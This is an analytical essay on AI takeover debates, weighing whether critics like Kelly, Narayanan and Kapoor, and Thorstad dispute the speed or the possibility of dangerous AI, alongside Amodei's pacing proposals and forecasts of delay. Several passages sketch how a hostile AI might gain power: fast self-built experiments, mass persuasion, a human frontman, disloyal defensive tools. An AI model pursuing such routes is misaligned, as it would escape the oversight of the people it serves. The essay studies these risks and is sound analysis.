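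Toner acknowledges limits to her proposal. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may also take longer than the buffer lasts. And her argument covers only misuse by people. An AI seeking power for itself would probably be one of the most advanced systems, so it could act before its capabilities had spread, leaving almost no buffer. Defences already built against human attackers might still slow it down.

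### Amodei's request for "an extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei calls for deliberately slowing AI development. He writes that gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He also wants society to have time to decide how to use the technology. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says the time is also for running AI companies more carefully, learning what happens inside the models, and testing them more thoroughly. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's, which would help check that the company uses the extra time for this work.

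He estimates that a swarm capable of taking over the internet is 6–12 months away. If so, the extra year or two he requests would put it 18 months to three years away. That is enough time for many software repairs, but it is short for legislation. We don't know whether it is enough for alignment, because nobody can say how long that research will take.

Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay is much too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI nebulous. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei and his critics agree that delay is valuable, but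 neither side has a measurement showing how much is enough.

The measures now under discussion would delay automation by much less than a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland and his colleagues modelled this rule on the generous assumption that it applied to every improvement from January 2027. In their model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the takeoff, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest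 that a rule can impose a long wait on each model and still delay the final result only modestly, presumably because researchers keep working with the models they already have.

Competition with China also limits how long the United States could slow down. Kumari (2026, *AI slow down*) reports that Amodei accepts this limit, while President Trump opposes slowing down at all. If Chinese companies are seven to nine months behind and keep up their pace, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down for a year or two.

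ChinaTalk gives reasons to think Chinese laboratories would not keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the Chinese laboratories recover about half of it through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held back new models for six more months, their rivals would have nothing newer to learn from in that time, and the gap might hardly change. Giving up computing power would reduce the lead more. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each halving of the advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat without falling behind, though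 the estimates rest on little evidence about distillation.

A longer delay would probably need an agreement, and each side would have to check that the other was keeping it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives reasons to doubt that they could. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, and later arms treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only in countries that gave them access.

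## Finding out whether critics and proponents dispute speed or possibility

A critic who writes that an AI could not do something without experiments may mean that it could not do it this year or that it never could. To tell which, a reader can check whether the author grants that AI could eventually reach the power in question, how long the author expects that to take, and what the author concludes about safety. If the text is vague about the eventual outcome, the reader can ask whether the author would expect a hostile AI to fail even if people left it alone for a century. If not, the author disputes only speed.

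### Whether AI could get there eventually

Kelly's 2008 essay on The Technium disputes only speed. He writes that many generations of experiments on living organisms must come "before such a difficult achievement as immortality is gained", which assumes that someone will gain it. He also predicts that nanotechnology and immortality will not arrive along with smarter-than-human AI, but he is responding to the expectation that AI would bring them instantly.

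By 2017, when he published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly also doubted that superhuman AI was possible. He argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also argues that each ability has a limit. Temperature, space and speed are finite as far as scientists know, so he expects intelligence to be finite too. He then asks about its limit, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

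A limit can exist and still be far away. Light, which sets the maximum speed, travels about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. Kelly's examples show that people are not at the top of every scale, since he calls a calculator a genius in maths and says that a squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns. He argues more convincingly that although machines as a class outdo people physically, no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is a fair reason to doubt that one AI will be best at every task, but a group of specialised AIs could still overpower people. Kelly concedes that the chance of some kind of AI singularity "is greater than zero".

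Amodei expects intelligence to be held back at first and later to find ways around most obstacles, though never around physical laws. He sees the question as mainly one of speed, writing that "The key question is how fast it all happens and in what order."

Yudkowsky and Soares treat slow experiments as an engineering problem. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that an AI could "build other devices that perform the experiments much faster". For example, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering each drug separately. The bacterium might also respond to radio signals, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. But designing such a bacterium could itself take many rounds of experiments, so the total wait might still be long.

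A critic of takeover scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum also disputes their speed. The critic sees obstacles to rapid research, developing new weapons and manipulating large groups, but accepts that none is necessarily insurmountable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify because they dispute both speed and possibility. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they say they expect slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because people and institutions take a long time to put new capabilities to use. But they also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They don't expect self-improvement to produce it, because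 an AI can't remove outside obstacles by redesigning itself. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor write "We do not know" about what follows the world they describe, which may be why readers differ about what they mean. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, takes Narayanan to expect AI to automate a very wide range of work, including most of the decisions of an executive like Tim Cook, but acknowledges that this may be a misreading.

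In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis he rejects as the claim that self-improving agents will "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". Because this definition includes speed, refuting the hypothesis would not rule out an agent that took two centuries to get there. He concludes that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". In the abstract of a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) had called them "scientifically implausible". The later wording is weaker, since an assumption can lack support and still be true.

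### How long they expect it to take

Kelly rules out instant results but gives no figure for an upper limit in either essay. He wrote in 2008 that AI would "hopefully" speed up discovery significantly, and in 2017 that it "certainly" would. So he became more confident that AI would speed up science even as he grew more doubtful that it would be superhuman.

His 2017 essay adds that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. This is a good reason to expect every new field to need some physical tests, but it doesn't show that a field will need many, because a simplified model can still answer the question at hand. For example, engineers can find out whether a bridge will stand without simulating every atom.

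Amodei estimates 5–10 years for a century of progress in biology, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic and social change to take decades. They cite the slow adoption of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered these models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose a suitable model automatically, so a product change removed much of the obstacle without waiting for habits to change. Their other example, air traffic control that still runs on mid-20th-century technology, is better evidence for delays of decades.

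The EA Forum critic expects a new weapons technology to take years, citing the F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The critic also notes that scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, without an obvious acceleration in progress. If institutions limit progress more than intelligence does, an AI could greatly speed up science only by reshaping society, which would require it to already have extensive control over people.

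This objection matters because it would make the route through research circular. However, a developer that wants faster research may willingly give laboratories and computers to an AI. The number of papers is also weak evidence, since progress can stay level when extra researchers only just make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Thorstad relies partly on this growing difficulty. In a blog post about his paper, he wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings will steadily slow down, even if AI does all the research. That doesn't follow, because smarter AI can also do research faster. Suppose each doubling of intelligence doubles the amount of research AI can do each month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each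 requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

Thorstad thinks the evidence favours a slowdown. According to *Summary*, an EA Forum outline of his paper, he argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. But a slowdown does not cap intelligence, and in the slower of the two examples, ten doublings take about 113 years and multiply it by about a thousand.

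*Rebooting the Singularity*, which defends the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, instead defines it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI begins to contribute to AI research. That could happen without any agent becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad and the hypothesis's defenders could therefore both be right, because they are discussing different hypotheses.

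### What they conclude about safety

Kelly's advice changed more than his argument about experiments did. In 2008 he told readers to relax. In 2017 he agreed that people should "engineer friendly AIs", but he compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which justifies some spending on prevention but should not govern climate policy or city planning. This is sensible if superhuman AI is as unlikely as he thinks, but it gives no guidance to someone who thinks superhuman AI is likely but slow to arrive.

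Amodei's 2024 essay mostly leaves hostile AI aside. His list of limits includes human ones, such as laws, clinical trial rules, and people's willingness to change their habits. Getting around these could mean breaking laws or harming people, and he writes that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things". An unaligned AI might, so his timetable can't simply be applied to a takeover. He discussed the dangers in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the follow-up to the first.

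Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety on control rather than slowness. They argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They add that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety. In May 2026, they said explicitly that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They instead recommend *resilience*, which means spreading defences throughout society. The incidents at OpenAI later that year count against the claim that control isn't hard, because the company's early July fixes held for only a day or two.

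The table sets out the answers.

| Author | Could AI get there eventually? | How long would it take? | What follows for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly on The Technium (2008) | Yes | More than a year, with no upper figure | Readers can relax |
| Kelly (2017) | Highly unlikely | Progress would not be instant | Build friendly AI, but don't let a remote risk govern policy |
| Amodei (2024) | Yes, within physical laws | 5–10 years for a century of biology | Mostly leaves hostile AI aside |
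| Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It (2025) | Yes | Less time than critics expect, with no date | People tend to die as a side effect |
| Kapoor and Narayanan (2025–2026) | Not through self-improvement; the far future is open | Decades for economic and social effects | People can keep control, and should build resilience |
| EA Forum critic | Possibly | Years for a new weapons technology | Researchers should study each step of a takeover |
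| Thorstad (2024) | His definition leaves a slow rise open | Not quickly | His argument doesn't cover slow takeovers |

Only Kelly in 2017 and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute possibility, and even they do so with reservations.

### Davidson and Epoch on computing

Davidson's paper for Forethought replies in part to a post from Epoch, which argued that a software intelligence explosion would stall for lack of computing. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research, so it borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Epoch concluded from that figure that the explosion would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

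Davidson could not work out where the tenfold limit came from, and he argues at length that the elasticity in AI research is probably higher. But he also writes that it is "hard to know if I actually disagree with Epoch on the bottom line". He hesitates because he too thinks the explosion, as he defines it, will probably not happen, and he puts its chance at 10–40%. Applying Epoch's borrowed figure literally would put the chance near zero, but treating it as a rough guide could lead to the lower end of Davidson's range.

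Early results would not settle the dispute either. If AI increased the thinking that goes into research tenfold, progress would become 2.4 times as fast at Epoch's elasticity and 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast across the range Davidson considers most likely. Researchers can't measure software progress nearly precisely enough to tell these apart, since their estimates of current efficiency growth run from threefold to tenfold a year. The predictions differ clearly only after a much larger increase. With a million times as much thinking, progress would become 5.6 times as fast at Epoch's elasticity and 24 to 1,000 times as fast across Davidson's range.

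Davidson asks whether software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year instead of a decade. The exchange does not address whether software can eventually become that efficient. Governments could pass and enforce a law like the EU AI Act in a decade but not in a year, so the elasticity matters a great deal to defenders, even if both sides expect the same software in the end.

### Amodei and his readers

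In a footnote to his 2024 essay, reproduced in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thinks AI will probably keep improving itself, but with a smaller effect than people imagine because extra intelligence helps less and less. He is making a claim about pace when he writes that AI's effect "will eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". Although "limited" sounds like a cap, he says in the same sentence that these factors matter most to "the speed of scientific progress outside AI".

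The reader who quoted the footnote objected, "I don't know how you become confident that there are 0 ways" to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks, arguing that AI systems would put many times more thought into them than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another reader noted that Amodei credits much of the progress in biology to a few tools that overcome complexity and missing data, and argued that similar tools should be able to speed up other fields. This reader suggested that human-like robots alone could make experiments at least ten times as fast as they would be if AI had to work through people.

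The objectors are right that listing obstacles doesn't prove they will hold, but they don't show that an AI would get round them quickly. The first reader forecast that if AI surpassed the top human experts in 2027 and whoever was in control went as fast as possible, energy production would grow more than ten-billionfold by 2035. That is 33 doublings in eight years, or about one every three months. In Binder's model of an automated economy, the first doubling alone takes four to five years. So the reader's forecast needs at least as much support as Amodei's claims about bottlenecks do.

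A commenter who works at Anthropic took a middle position. Assuming developers manage to align powerful AI, the commenter saw a 30–40% chance that nanotechnology, giant solar collectors around the sun and similar technologies would arrive within Amodei's 5–10 years, and thought they were likely in the long run. The commenter also expected people to prefer a slower pace. Amodei writes that society can absorb only so much change at once. Part of the delay he expects is therefore a choice, which an AI that ignored people's wishes would not have to respect.

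### From "slow" to "safe"

Kelly's advice to relax treats a delay as protection. Suppose smarter-than-human AI appears in 2045, as in his example, and the experiments it needs take another ten years. Someone who read the essay at 20 would then be 67. The advice would be sound only if people used those ten years to stop the AI or make it safe.

The inference also fails when defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because slow adoption then makes people less safe. If hospitals take five years to adopt AI tools, they may take just as long to adopt AI defences, while criminals use the same technology immediately.

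*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but rejects their conclusion because "the transformation can be slow and still be categorically different" from earlier ones. Two people can therefore make similar forecasts for the next ten years and still disagree about the danger.

Slowness is still some evidence of safety, since a longer plan gives people more chances to discover it.

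### From "possible in the end" to "dangerous soon"

Proponents can make the opposite mistake of treating evidence that something is possible as evidence that it will happen soon. Soares's argument about side effects describes what powerful AIs would do if they didn't care about people, but not when such AIs would exist. Estimates of physical limits show how much growth is possible, but not how fast it will happen. Similarly, a large asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth eventually, but that is no reason to expect one soon.

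To show that something possible will happen soon, a proponent needs to estimate how long it will take, using figures such as the number of experiments and the length of each, or the doubling time of an industry. These figures can change the answer greatly. In the earlier industrial example, slower doubling alone lengthened the delay from about 13 years to 80.

A distant danger may still require early action. If a defence takes 20 years to build and the danger is 25 years away, people have to start within five years.

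### What remains in dispute

The largest remaining disagreement is about the length of the delay. Some of it comes from estimating different things. Amodei's 5–10 years refers to biology, while Narayanan and Kapoor's decades refer to the whole economy, so both could be right. Neither estimate covers how long an AI would need to overcome people who resist it.

The authors also differ about whether defenders would use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control, but their optimism depends partly on governments investing in resilience. They complain that governments have been reluctant to do so, and they blame sclerosis in the American federal government.

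Another disagreement is whether a takeover needs the scarce input at all. Persuasion needs hardly any laboratories or factories. The EA Forum critic doubts that it would work, because leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty largely through personal presence and accomplishments. An AI that worked through a human frontman would depend on that person, and governments could freeze its money. These problems would make it harder for an AI to raise a loyal army. However, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the popularity of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. People can evidently become attached to something they know only through a screen, though this doesn't show that they would obey it.

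### The best case for a level ceiling

A minority holds that AI could never reach the threshold. *The Power of Intelligence* suggests looking for such a limit by imagining a mind with unlimited computing and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. If this mind can't do something, no lesser AI can either.

This method suits Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothesis about *irreducible error*, which holds that some events are so unpredictable that no forecaster could do much better than a well-trained human team. Suppose the best possible forecaster correctly predicts how people will react 80% of the time and a good team does so 78% of the time. A plan that requires ten correct predictions in a row would then succeed about 10.7% of the time with the best forecaster and 8.3% with the team, a difference of only about 2.4 percentage points.

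If persuasion has a similar limit, an AI can't easily gain power by persuading people or foresee everything its opponents will do. It then has to rely on physical means, nearly all of which belong to people at first. Kording argues that intelligence saturates, which limits how much an AI can achieve with a small share of those means. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, so defenders benefit from each improvement too. Together these claims make a much stronger case than Kelly's general point that everything is finite, because they also block routes to power that need few machines.

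Each claim is open to doubt, however. A plateau in human performance may not be a natural limit. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, people had reached about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures before AlphaFold reached about 90%. The same reply calls Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion false or soon to be false. Their comparison of AI with people who use AI may also stop being useful. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward sheer speed of calculation.

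Even if the limits on skill are real, an AI that is only as persuasive as a good salesperson can still talk to millions of people at once. And if defenders rely on AI tools that turn out to be disloyal, they lose their supposed advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Forecasting is the easiest part of the thesis to test, because the outcomes eventually become known. If AI systems kept improving at other tasks for many years but only matched the best human teams at forecasting elections and wars, that would be good evidence that forecasting skill has a ceiling.
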